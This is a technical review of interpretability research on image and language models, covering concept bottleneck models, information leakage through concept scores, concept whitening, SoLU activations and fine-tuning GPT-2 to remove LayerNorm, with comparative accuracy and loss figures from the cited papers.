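Collecting labelled examples limits how many concepts a bottleneck can have. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes most of the alternatives in one form. A matrix of concept directions turns activations into scores, a linear classifier turns scores into answers, and training minimises the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. Koh and colleagues' joint and sequential models learn the directions with λ above zero. Later methods drop the concept loss by setting λ to zero and get the directions from another source.

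Concept directions can come from CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and text in a shared latent space, so that a photograph of a striped shirt lands near the word "stripes". The text network's output for a word can serve as the concept direction, so nobody has to label images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up each class in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and used related words as concepts, such as "whiskers" for "cat". Using 206 of these concepts instead of the 170 labelled ones reduced the performance loss on CIFAR-10 from 11.1 points to 5.5. On COCO-Stuff, 822 concepts reduced it from 2.9 to 1.5. They caution that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts, such as the "blue-whitish veil" of some melanomas.

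Label-free concept bottleneck models and LaBo both use concepts written by a large language model. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) reports lower accuracy for both than for a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the same frozen CLIP activations. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a bird dataset, the label-free model averaged 71.3% and the probe 77.0%, with a gap of almost ten points on birds alone. With a stronger version of CLIP, LaBo averaged 85.7% over 11 datasets and the probe 87.4%.

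Scores for language-derived concepts have a looser meaning than scores learned from concept labels. In Koh and colleagues' model, the "black wings" unit learned from labels marking whether a bird has black wings. The score for a language-derived concept often reflects only how close CLIP places an image to a phrase. Language models also propose concepts that no photograph can show, such as the taste of a food, and CLIP scores those too.

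### A vector for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, keep the human labels but give each concept several numbers instead of one. For each image and each concept, the network computes a vector c⁺ for the case where the concept is present and a vector c⁻ for the case where it is absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

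c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

A linear classifier receives the mixtures for all the concepts. To correct a mistake, a person sets p to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors.

Images that share a concept can have different vectors for it. For one crow, c⁺ for "black wings" might be (1.0, 0.3), and for one raven it might be (1.0, −0.7). The model reports black wings for both birds, but the classifier can use the second number to tell them apart. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues observed something like this for "has white wings", where birds of the same species had similar vectors. They see it as a sign of richer concepts, but it also means that the vector contains information beyond the named concept, which is called leakage.

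Vector models improve accuracy most when single scores are inadequate. In one artificial task, the label is the exclusive-or of two concepts, meaning it is true when exactly one of them is present. The concepts fully determine the label, but a linear classifier using two yes-or-no scores can get at most three of the four combinations right. In another, the concepts leave out much of what determines the label, and vector models beat single-score bottlenecks by up to 45 points.

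Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also sorted photographs of celebrities' faces into 256 classes using only six yes-or-no concepts. Six concepts have 64 combinations, so a bottleneck that passes on only those six answers can output at most 64 of the classes. If the classes were equally common, it would be right at most 25% of the time. The concept embedding model beat the single-score bottlenecks. It also beat, by about five points, a network of the same size trained without concepts. That second advantage must come from better training, since the network trained without concepts had no bottleneck. The concept labels probably helped, as they did on Koh and colleagues' bird data.

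Adding unnamed units next to the concept scores also recovered the accuracy. But when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected wrong concepts in that design, its predictions barely improved, which suggests that the classifier relied mostly on the unnamed units. Corrections did improve the predictions of the concept embedding model. While training it, they had replaced a random quarter of the predicted concept probabilities with the true values, so the classifier learned to respond to corrections.

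### Recent work on frozen networks

Gong and colleagues' method, PCBM-ReD, reverses the usual order by first looking for directions that the trained network already uses and then naming them. A sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large set, finds candidate directions. A model that handles both images and text describes the images that activate each candidate most strongly. A language model then turns the descriptions into a short phrase and discards phrases that are vague or irrelevant to the task. An algorithm then repeatedly picks the remaining phrase whose CLIP direction most improves the reconstruction of the images' activations.

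Each image's activations then become a weighted sum of a few concept directions plus a remainder:

z = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + ε.

PCBM-ReD discards the remainder ε and trains a linear classifier on the rest, so it has no residual path. Its accuracy averaged 86.97% over the 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for the linear probe. It beat the probe by 0.6 points on ImageNet but trailed it by 1.8 points on HAM10000, where the models that generated the descriptions may have lacked the right medical vocabulary.

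The probe is a fair baseline for measuring the effect of the concept layer. Gong and colleagues call it an end-to-end model, but its image network is frozen, and fine-tuning the whole network might have raised accuracy further. They also report a comparison that involves no classifier training. CLIP can classify an image by finding the class whose text, "This is a photo of" followed by the class name, lies closest to it. Average accuracy with this method was 69.69% with the original activations and 69.73% with the reconstructed ones. Extra training could not have compensated for lost information here, so this is strong evidence that the discarded part of the activations mattered little for these tasks.

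Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, replace the classifier on a frozen medical network with if-then rules. They divide each endoscopy image into 196 patches and cluster the patches' activations into a few typical patterns, called prototypes, for normal and abnormal tissue. A rule might classify a patch as abnormal if its similarity to one abnormal prototype is "high" and its similarity to a normal one is "low". A vote over the patch labels then classifies the whole image. The table compares the rules with two standard classifiers that use the same activations from the network's final block. Dice measures the overlap between predicted and true polyp areas, where 1 is a perfect match.

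| Task and measure | Network pretrained on | Rules | Linear probe | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KID, AUC | Endoscopy | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| KID, AUC | ImageNet | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Kvasir-v2, AUC | Endoscopy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Kvasir-v2, AUC | ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Kvasir-SEG, Dice | Endoscopy | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Kvasir-SEG, Dice | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

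Vasilakakis and Iakovidis conclude that interpretability does not significantly reduce performance. This is true of Kvasir-v2 with the endoscopy network, but elsewhere the rules usually lost three points or more. For recognising polyps in KID, they lost six or seven points even with the endoscopy network. In all three tasks, the rules lost more with ImageNet pretraining than with the endoscopy network. A network trained on images similar to those in the task seems to group them in a way that a few prototypes can summarise. The rules relax the requirement that concepts be named, because a prototype is only a cluster of patches that a person can look at, labelled only "normal" or "abnormal".

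*Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci, 2026) makes a much smaller change to the network. It uses tabular data, where every input already has a name, such as the frequency of a word in an email. The added layer multiplies each input by its own trainable weight before passing it to the frozen network. Every weight starts at 1, so the model is initially identical to the original. Inputs whose weights stay large after training are treated as important.

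Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 97.3% on spam, a difference of about three emails in a test set of 1,034. It rose from 80.0% to 82.7% on a liver cancer dataset and from 94.5% to 97.0% on a breast cancer one. But the liver dataset has only 48 samples, and a tenth of them were used for testing, so one sample changes the accuracy by about 20 points and the liver gain is weak evidence. The layer also explains much less than a bottleneck does, because it ranks the inputs but doesn't show what the network does with them afterwards.

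By contrast, *PiPS* (2026) adds an interpretable step without changing the predictions. It rotates the activations just before the final linear classifier of a frozen segmentation network so that the axes line up better with recognisable patterns, then adjusts the classifier's weights to compensate. However, the predictions still depend on information that has no name.

### How the gap varies with the concepts

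These papers are difficult to compare because they use different networks and datasets, but CIFAR-100 allows a fairly clean comparison. Yuksekgonul and colleagues and Gong and colleagues both used the ResNet50 version of CLIP and report 70.1% for a linear classifier without concepts. DN-CBM, included in the table, uses a sparse autoencoder's features as its concepts and names them afterwards.

| Source of the concepts | Concepts only | With residual path |
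|---|---|---|
| 170 concepts from labelled images | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| 527 concepts from ConceptNet | 60.0% | 69.1% |
| Written by a language model (label-free) | 65.1% | not reported |
| Found in the network, then named (DN-CBM) | 67.5% | not reported |
| Found, named and selected to reconstruct activations (PCBM-ReD) | 70.0% | not reported |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the strict bottleneck's loss in performance shrinks from 18 points to almost nothing. With a residual path, the loss is at most about two points and depends little on the choice of concepts. The methods also differ in how they compute scores and train classifiers, so the concepts may not account for all of the improvement.

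Adding concepts improves performance up to a point. Gong and colleagues found that accuracy was already reasonable with 50 concepts and almost stopped improving at about 300, and that the number needed didn't depend on the number of classes. In one of Vasilakakis and Iakovidis's tests, going from five prototypes per class to fifteen raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.85. But in Koh and colleagues' tests, performance fell by 2.4 points or more with 112 attributes that fully determine a bird's species, while it did not fall with ten clinical features on knee X-rays. A concept set has to be complete, and the network has to be able to recognise each concept in the image.

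*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks, reports that when the set of named concepts is incomplete, the model either loses the information the concepts don't cover or lets it leak through the concept scores. Adding concepts or using a more complex classifier can recover accuracy, but makes the model harder to understand.

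The top and bottom rows of the table also differ in how the concepts were chosen. People picked the 170 labelled concepts without regard to what the network represents, whereas PCBM-ReD selects concepts that reconstruct the network's activations. PCBM-ReD's accuracy depends on which directions its concepts cover, not on their names. Enough independent directions would preserve the activations even if they were chosen at random.

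A small loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the names are right. *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman et al., 2025) reports that many of DN-CBM's features did not seem to match their assigned names. Byrman et al. changed the method so that features and names matched better. People in a user study found the new concepts more interpretable, but accuracy fell slightly.

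## If accuracy is unchanged, is the layer really interpretable?

Accuracy may stay the same because the new layer still contains all the information the old one did. A layer of named scores could then be the old black-box layer with labels attached, and good predictions would not be evidence that the labels are right.

In the earlier three-bit example, the label is the majority of the bits, and a classifier that receives yes-or-no answers for only the first two can't exceed 75%. But most concept scores are soft, meaning that they can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose training produces these scores for the first bit:

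| First bit | Third bit | Score named "first bit" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

If we read every score above 0.5 as "yes", the score is always right about the first bit. The classifier can also recover the third bit from the score's exact value, so it reaches 100% on the task. This is called leakage, and concept accuracy, the usual check, doesn't detect it. Someone who sets a score to exactly 0 or 1, intending to change only the first bit, also deletes the information about the third.

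Margeloiu and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept bottlenecks leak when the concept scores and the classifier train together. Joint training lowers the task loss by putting any useful information into the scores, whether or not it belongs to the concept. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested training the scores first, without the task labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues tested that remedy in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) and found that the scores still leaked.

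### Predicting parity from irrelevant concepts

Mahinpei and colleagues trained networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, using "is 4" and "is 5" as the two concepts. They removed every 4 and 5, so the true answer to both was "no" for every remaining image. The true answers therefore contain no information about parity, and a classifier given only those answers would be right 50% of the time. They trained one network to output a score for each concept, then froze it and trained a second network to predict parity from the scores. The second network was right 69% of the time.

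This works because a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and "not 4" images lie at different distances from it. The direction in which these images vary most predicts parity with 86% accuracy on its own, and the two scores had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with that direction. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes computing concept scores as projecting the images onto a few directions, which preserves some of the structure of the data.

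The concepts don't even need a meaning. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues kept only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and made up concepts by drawing random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values. An image has a concept if it falls on one side of that concept's boundary. They compared parity predictions from soft scores with those from hard, yes-or-no answers.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard answers | Accuracy with soft scores |
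|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that sees all 784 pixels reaches 99%, so a bottleneck with 100 meaningless concepts loses less than seven points. Some bottlenecks with real concepts in the previous section lost more. With hard answers, accuracy levels off at about 78%. This may be partly because the experiment drew its boundaries by giving every pixel a weight between 0 and 1, so each concept mostly measured how much ink an image contained.

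Accuracy also depends on details unrelated to the concepts. In a synthetic task with two input features and three concepts, the true concept labels predicted the answer 74.5% of the time. A bottleneck reached 95.9% when its scores could be any number and 89.5% when a sigmoid function limited them to between 0 and 1. A network without a bottleneck reached 99.3%. The small drop from 99.3% to 95.9% therefore doesn't mean that the three concepts nearly explain the task.

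### When a needed concept is missing

Mahinpei and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the three-bit example. The label was true if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the concepts were whether each number was positive. They gave a jointly trained bottleneck only two of the three concepts. Its accuracy exceeded 90% and its AUC was 0.999, while a network given the true values of the two concepts scored 75%, exactly the ceiling calculated earlier. (Mahinpei and colleagues put that ceiling at about 83%, which is too high.)

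To locate the extra information, they measured each score's purity by testing how well it predicted each concept. Because the three concepts are independent, a pure score should predict its own concept perfectly and the others with an AUC of 0.5. The two named scores each predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

Even when the network had a spare, unnamed unit, the named scores still predicted the missing concept, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The spare unit did not reliably learn that concept, and its AUC for it varied widely between runs. Some leakage remained even when all three concepts had names, with scores predicting concepts other than their own at AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. This matters for concept whitening, which has many unnamed axes, because spare capacity can hold other information but the training doesn't force the information into it.

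### Reading three concepts from one whitened channel

Whitening removes all correlation between channels, so one might expect it to help. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to decide whether a digit is less than 4. Their network had five convolutional layers, and they replaced its last batch normalisation layer with concept whitening. They aligned two of the new layer's eight channels with "is 1" and "is 2", but aligned none with "is 3".

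The network passed the three checks that Chen and colleagues used. The channels were less correlated than before, each named channel detected its own concept with an AUC above 0.9, and images of different concepts had become less similar. Mahinpei and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network to recognise the concepts from a single whitened channel. It predicted any of the three concepts from any one of the eight channels with more than 95% accuracy.

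The checks missed this partly because they reduce each channel's feature map to a single number per image, while the later layers of most networks receive the whole map. The pattern within the map can reveal a 2 or a 3 even if the map's overall level responds only to a 1.

The other reason is that uncorrelated channels can still depend on each other. Suppose channel A is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and channel B is 1 when A is 0 and −0.5 otherwise. Their correlation is zero because B is the same at A = −1 as at A = 1, yet A completely determines B. Whitening removes only linear relationships, and a later non-linear layer can use the non-linear ones that remain.

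The 95% figure should be compared with 83%, the accuracy of always answering "no" to "is this a 2?" if the six digits are equally common. A perfectly pure "is 1" score couldn't improve on that 83%. The leak is therefore real, but smaller than a comparison with 50% would suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues give no matching figure for the original batch-normalised network, so we can't tell whether or how whitening changed the leak.

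They also chose to report a run in which both named channels detected their concepts well, although in most runs only one did. A single run is enough to prove that a layer can pass the checks and still leak, but not enough to establish how often this happens. The frequent failures also suggest that the network was a poor fit for the method. A channel in such a shallow network may still be a blurred picture of the digit. The maps at the 16th layer of ResNet18 are coarser and come after much more processing, and nobody has published the same test there.

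A channel can also contain information that the network doesn't use. In this network, pooling directly after the whitened layer reduces each channel to one number, so the final classifier doesn't receive the patterns that the test network used. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that the classifier's weight on the "is 1" channel was 0.874 and its weight on "is 2" only 0.056, although both concepts matter equally for the task. One explanation is that the classifier identified 2s from other channels. The weights would then describe the network correctly but be a poor guide to how much each concept matters for the task.

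Chen and colleagues have a reasonable defence, because they claimed only to show how a layer represents chosen concepts, not to explain the whole computation. A "bed" axis that also carries other information can still rank photographs by how bed-like they are. The finding that early axes respond to colour also doesn't depend on each axis carrying only one concept. The importance scores from the skin-lesion experiment are harder to defend. Shuffling the "size at least 10 mm" axis between images removes all the information on that axis, so the resulting rise in loss may not come from lesion size.

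### Putting a number on leakage

In a jointly trained bottleneck, the weight λ on the concept loss affects how much the scores leak. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained bottlenecks on a task where the answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. With λ = 0.01, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the answer than like the concept. The two concepts fully determine the answer, so leakage can occur even when no concept is missing.

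They separate two kinds of leakage. A score has concepts-task leakage if it tells us more about the label than the true concept does:

I(score; label) > I(concept; label),

where I is mutual information, as before. It has interconcept leakage if it tells us more about another concept than its own concept does. By this definition, the 78% accuracy from hard random concepts is not leakage, because the true answers themselves contained that much information about parity. The further 14 points from soft scores are.

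Parisini and colleagues report that their measures strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts. They attribute leakage to weak concept training, missing concepts, scores with too much capacity, and a final classifier of the wrong form. The last cause would apply to the earlier exclusive-or task, where extra information in the scores would help a linear classifier.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage for the whole layer with one number. One classifier is trained to predict the label from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. The leakage is how much adding the scores reduces the cross-entropy loss. In the three-bit example, the loss is 0.35 with only the true values of the first two bits and zero when the leaky score is added, so the leakage is 0.35.

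On simulated data with a known amount of leakage, their estimates mostly rose and fell as they should. But the estimates depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, though the true quantity cannot be. A small estimate on real data is therefore hard to interpret.

A leakage score near zero can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both of Parisini and colleagues' measures to four kinds of bottleneck. The ordinary bottleneck had a concepts-task score of 0.052, and concept embedding models, which use a vector for each concept, scored 0.098. An energy-based model scored only 0.002, but that was because it predicts the label from the image and hardly relies on its concept predictions.

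*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* measures how much a model's internal representation reveals about properties that have no name in the model. On a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, the representation in a network without concepts removed 45% of the uncertainty about such properties, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. The figure was 18% for an ordinary bottleneck and 47% for the energy-based model. The ordinary bottleneck's representation also removed 21% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which was irrelevant to the label. Training a score to predict its concept doesn't stop it from carrying other information, so the paper argues that these models never had a true bottleneck.

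### Do the scores match their concepts at all?

A leaky score carries information beyond its concept, but a score can also fail to measure the concept it is named after. This is a particular risk for bottlenecks on frozen networks, because their concepts come from other datasets or from models such as CLIP. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) call a layer of scores faithful if it predicts the true concepts on the task's images as well as any such layer could.

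A control experiment used random directions in place of the concept directions and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose towards that of the unrestricted network as the number of random directions increased. Bottlenecks with real concepts from three common sources did only slightly better than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions.

As the previous section noted, enough random directions preserve the activations, so the new classifier can reconstruct them and apply the original classifier. If the activations vary in only m independent directions, scores along m random directions are almost certainly enough, however many channels there are. Real activations probably lie near a curved surface rather than a flat one, but a similar result holds, and the number of scores needed depends mainly on the surface's dimension. Evaluations of a bottleneck should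 therefore compare its accuracy with that of random scores as well as with guessing.

Schmalwasser and colleagues then used synthetic images in which they knew every concept. Each image contains one object, and the task is to identify which of 36 combinations of shape, colour and texture it has. They trained the concept scores in several ways and made two predictions from each set of scores, one with a classifier trained on the scores, as usual, and one with a fixed rule that always gives the right answer if the concept scores are correct.

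| Source of concept training | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained classifier | Task accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier solved the task every time, even when the concepts were so poor that the fixed rule did little better than guessing. The object detector often missed concepts that were present. Its concept accuracy still looks respectable, presumably because most concepts are absent from any one image.

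Random labelling errors did little damage because they average out during training, but systematic errors don't average out, such as when a model labels a boat as present whenever it detects water. The synthetic shapes were unlike the photographs that CLIP and the detector were trained on, so labels for ordinary photographs should usually be better. But users of these methods rarely have the true concept labels needed to detect the problem, and task accuracy doesn't reveal it.

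The two faults can occur separately. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained on true labels from the task images, every concept was correct, but the classifier still used leaked information, according to one published measure.

Opsahl and Antun showed that a model can predict the same correct-looking concepts while giving different answers. They altered images too slightly for a person to notice, changing the predicted class but none of the predicted concepts, so a user would see the same explanation for both answers. This attack succeeded for 57% of the bird photographs in their test set. Their bottleneck had learned the bird concepts badly, which may have made it easier to attack. On synthetic shapes, where it had learned the concepts well, the attack still succeeded for 27% to 36% of the images.

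### What closing the leak costs

Hard scores are the simplest remedy for leakage. The network rounds each concept prediction to "yes" or "no" before passing it to the classifier, so 0.9 and 0.7 both become "yes". Some leakage is still possible, because the mistakes in the concept predictions can depend on the label.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes an information penalty instead. The training loss includes the squared distance between each score and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Every image with the concept should then receive nearly the same score, so the score can carry little other information. The table compares both remedies with an ordinary bottleneck. Leakage is the percentage by which the representation reduces uncertainty about useful but unnamed properties. In the hard-score model, concept predictions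 can also depend on one another.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strong penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, hard scores | Accuracy, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

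On the first two datasets, the named concepts contain little information about the label, and preventing leakage lowers accuracy by at least 70 points. The ordinary bottleneck's near-perfect accuracy came almost entirely from information outside those concepts. If we looked only at its accuracy and its perfect concept predictions, it would seem an ideal interpretable model.

The strong penalty lowered accuracy by one to five points on the three photographic datasets. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and hardly reduced leakage. A weak penalty lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points on these datasets, and on birds accuracy was slightly higher than without it, but it removed little of the leakage there. On Shapes3D, the weak penalty reduced leakage from 18.1 to 2.5 with no loss of accuracy.

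The loss in accuracy depends heavily on how many of the relevant concepts have names. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts instead of the usual 112. An independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little, was 47.6% accurate. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units reached 73.3%.

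### Should the leak stay open?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues from this gap that some leakage is desirable. When the named concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage is less accurate and still can't explain the part of the answer that those concepts don't cover. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information stays separate from the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects a concept.

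Training adds a second task loss, computed after replacing all the predicted concepts with their true values. This encourages the network to use the named units for the concepts and the unnamed units only for the remaining information. In the model with 500 unnamed units, correcting concepts barely improved predictions without this loss, but helped once it was added. The model trained with the loss still detected concepts about as well as the independent bottleneck, with an average AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%.

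Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each bird species. The leaky and independent models shared an average of 4.3 of the five, compared with 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starts. This is evidence that the leaky model uses its named concepts similarly to the independent model. It is only weak evidence about the 500 unnamed units, whose smaller weights could add up to a large contribution. The 26-point difference in accuracy must come largely from those units, and no concept score explains it.

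Whether that is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Spread is not one of the concepts, so the model may encode it in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the model's information about spread. Benign leakage would avoid this problem, because correcting the grade would leave the information about spread unchanged. But the doctor still couldn't see that spread had influenced the recommendation, or check whether that information was correct.

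*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the values of the concepts should determine the model's output. It also argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Better design can remove losses from poor training or an unsuitable classifier, but no design can meet that standard and keep full accuracy if the concepts leave out information about the label.

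### Hidden information without concept labels

Information can also hide in layers that have no named concepts. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic changed the activation function of language models to make individual neurons easier to interpret. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each activation by a weight:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

The softmax weights are positive, add up to 1 and are largest for the largest activations. Multiplying the activations by these weights turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A signal spread over many neurons shrinks much more than a signal in one neuron, which should encourage the network to give each neuron a single meaning.

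Models with SoLU alone predicted text less well. Elhage and colleagues recovered the performance by adding a LayerNorm after it, and in blinded tests people could still find a plausible meaning for more neurons than in ordinary models. But LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation of the activations, so it enlarges small ones. For example, SoLU reduces (0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1) to about (0.06, 0.03, 0, −0.02), and LayerNorm turns that into (1.4, 0.4, −0.5, −1.3). A signal spread over many neurons therefore reaches the next layer at full strength. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that SoLU may make some features easier to find while hiding others more deeply, and that the LayerNorm which restored the performance may let the hidden ones reach the next layer.

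## Can normalisation be made linear in a trained language model?

LayerNorm also makes language models without SoLU harder to analyse, because it puts a non-linear step before every block. Researchers have replaced every LayerNorm with a fixed linear map in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Most of the resulting models predict text slightly worse than equally fine-tuned models that kept LayerNorm, and one fails badly on a few unusual inputs.

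### How one division connects every component

The residual stream is the vector that passes from block to block in a transformer. Attention blocks add information from other tokens to it, and MLP blocks add the results of processing each token separately. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to the input of every block and again before the output layer computes the logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token.

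LayerNorm computes

LN(x) = γ(x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's own activations. We can merge every step into the neighbouring weights except the division by σ, which depends on x, unlike the constant divisors of batch normalisation in a finished network.

Suppose the residual stream is the sum of two components' outputs, A = (3, −3, 3, −3) and B = (4, 4, −4, −4). The sum, (7, 1, −1, −7), has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, so A's part of the normalised vector is (0.6, −0.6, 0.6, −0.6). Without B, the standard deviation would be 3 and A's part would be (1, −1, 1, −1). B therefore shrinks A's contribution by 40%, although the two vectors are at right angles. Every component changes the standard deviation in this way, so each component can affect almost everything that comes after it.

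Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, lists three resulting difficulties. We can't tell how much a component changes the logits from the vector it adds alone. We can't split the network cleanly into separate paths. And nobody knows whether the model uses LayerNorm for some important computation. Researchers often treat σ as a constant when they analyse a model, although it isn't one. Heimersheim changed GPT-2 to make σ constant.

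### Replacing the standard deviation with a constant

The replacement layer computes

γ(x − μ)/σ̄ + β,

where σ̄ is an average of σ over many tokens. This is a good approximation for most tokens, because their standard deviations are similar. The main exceptions are the first token of a sequence and the marker that separates documents. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the length of the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium and found that it grew to about 3,600, nearly ten times the length at other positions. If we divide it by a constant that suits the other tokens, it stays nearly ten times too long.

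GPT-2 Small has 25 LayerNorms, two in each of its 12 layers and one at the end. When Heimersheim replaced them all at once, the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, and fine-tuning couldn't repair the model. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 possible tokens would give a loss of 10.8. The replacement probably failed because errors build up. Each wrongly scaled input changes what a block adds to the residual stream, so the constants measured in the intact model no longer suit the later layers.

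Heimersheim therefore replaced the layers gradually and fine-tuned the model between replacements. Initially, the first token and the document marker had their own constant, which Heimersheim phased out near the end. The best model took 1,200 fine-tuning steps of about half a million tokens each.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. After a short period of ordinary fine-tuning, they replace the LayerNorms before the MLP blocks one at a time, starting with the first block and training for a few steps between replacements. They then do the same for the attention blocks. Each attention block uses its normalised input to decide which tokens to attend to (through queries and keys) and to compute what information to copy from them (the values). They replace the normalisation for the queries and keys first, then for the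 values, and finally the LayerNorm before the output layer. In GPT-2 Small, this takes 37 replacements between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run. Because σ drifts during fine-tuning, they keep updating its average and fix the constant for each LayerNorm only when they replace it.

They also add an auxiliary loss,

λ × average of (σ − σ̂)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of one token's vector just before the output layer, and σ̂ is the average over tokens other than the first one and the document markers. The penalty pushes the unusual tokens towards the same scale as the rest. Afterwards, the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium had a length of only 300 to 500 throughout the network. Its length also fell in runs without the auxiliary loss, so the model partly adapts to the constant by itself. But an early version of the method without this loss worked only on GPT-2 Small and failed on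 larger models.

The loss rose most sharply when Baroni and colleagues replaced the LayerNorms before the MLP blocks. This may be partly because they replaced these first, when the model had had little time to even out its vectors. But training most often broke down completely, with exploding gradients, while they were replacing the normalisations for the attention values. In some trial runs, they could replace all the MLP normalisations at once, or all those for queries and keys, but they always had to leave gaps between the replacements for the values.

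Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, showed that the layers don't have to go one by one. In their method, each layer outputs a mixture,

g × LayerNorm + (1 − g) × linear map,

and g falls smoothly from 1 to 0 in every layer at once. In GPT-2 XL this takes about 650 steps. All the layers change together and the model survives, so the earlier failure probably came from changing them abruptly.

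### What the change costs

The fine-tuned control had the same number of training steps and the same learning rates, but no auxiliary loss. The table gives cross-entropy loss on held-out text from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used for fine-tuning. The last two columns come from the gradual method of Kanavalau and colleagues.

| GPT-2 size | Original | Control | Replaced in sequence | All tapered | All but the last tapered |
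|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 | 3.058 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 | 2.755 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 | 2.628 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 | 2.514 |

Removing the LayerNorms from GPT-2 Small raises its loss by 0.067, from 3.013 to 3.080, compared with a control that was fine-tuned but kept them. The original model has a loss of 3.101, so comparing only with the original would make the removal look like an improvement. The same is true at every model size.

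The gap from the control is smaller in the larger models, at 0.014 for Large and 0.025 for XL with sequential replacement. Neither method is consistently better. Tapering every layer matched the control in GPT-2 Large but left a gap of 0.051 in XL, about twice that of sequential replacement. Each entry in the table comes from only one model, so differences of about 0.01 may reflect chance variation between training runs.

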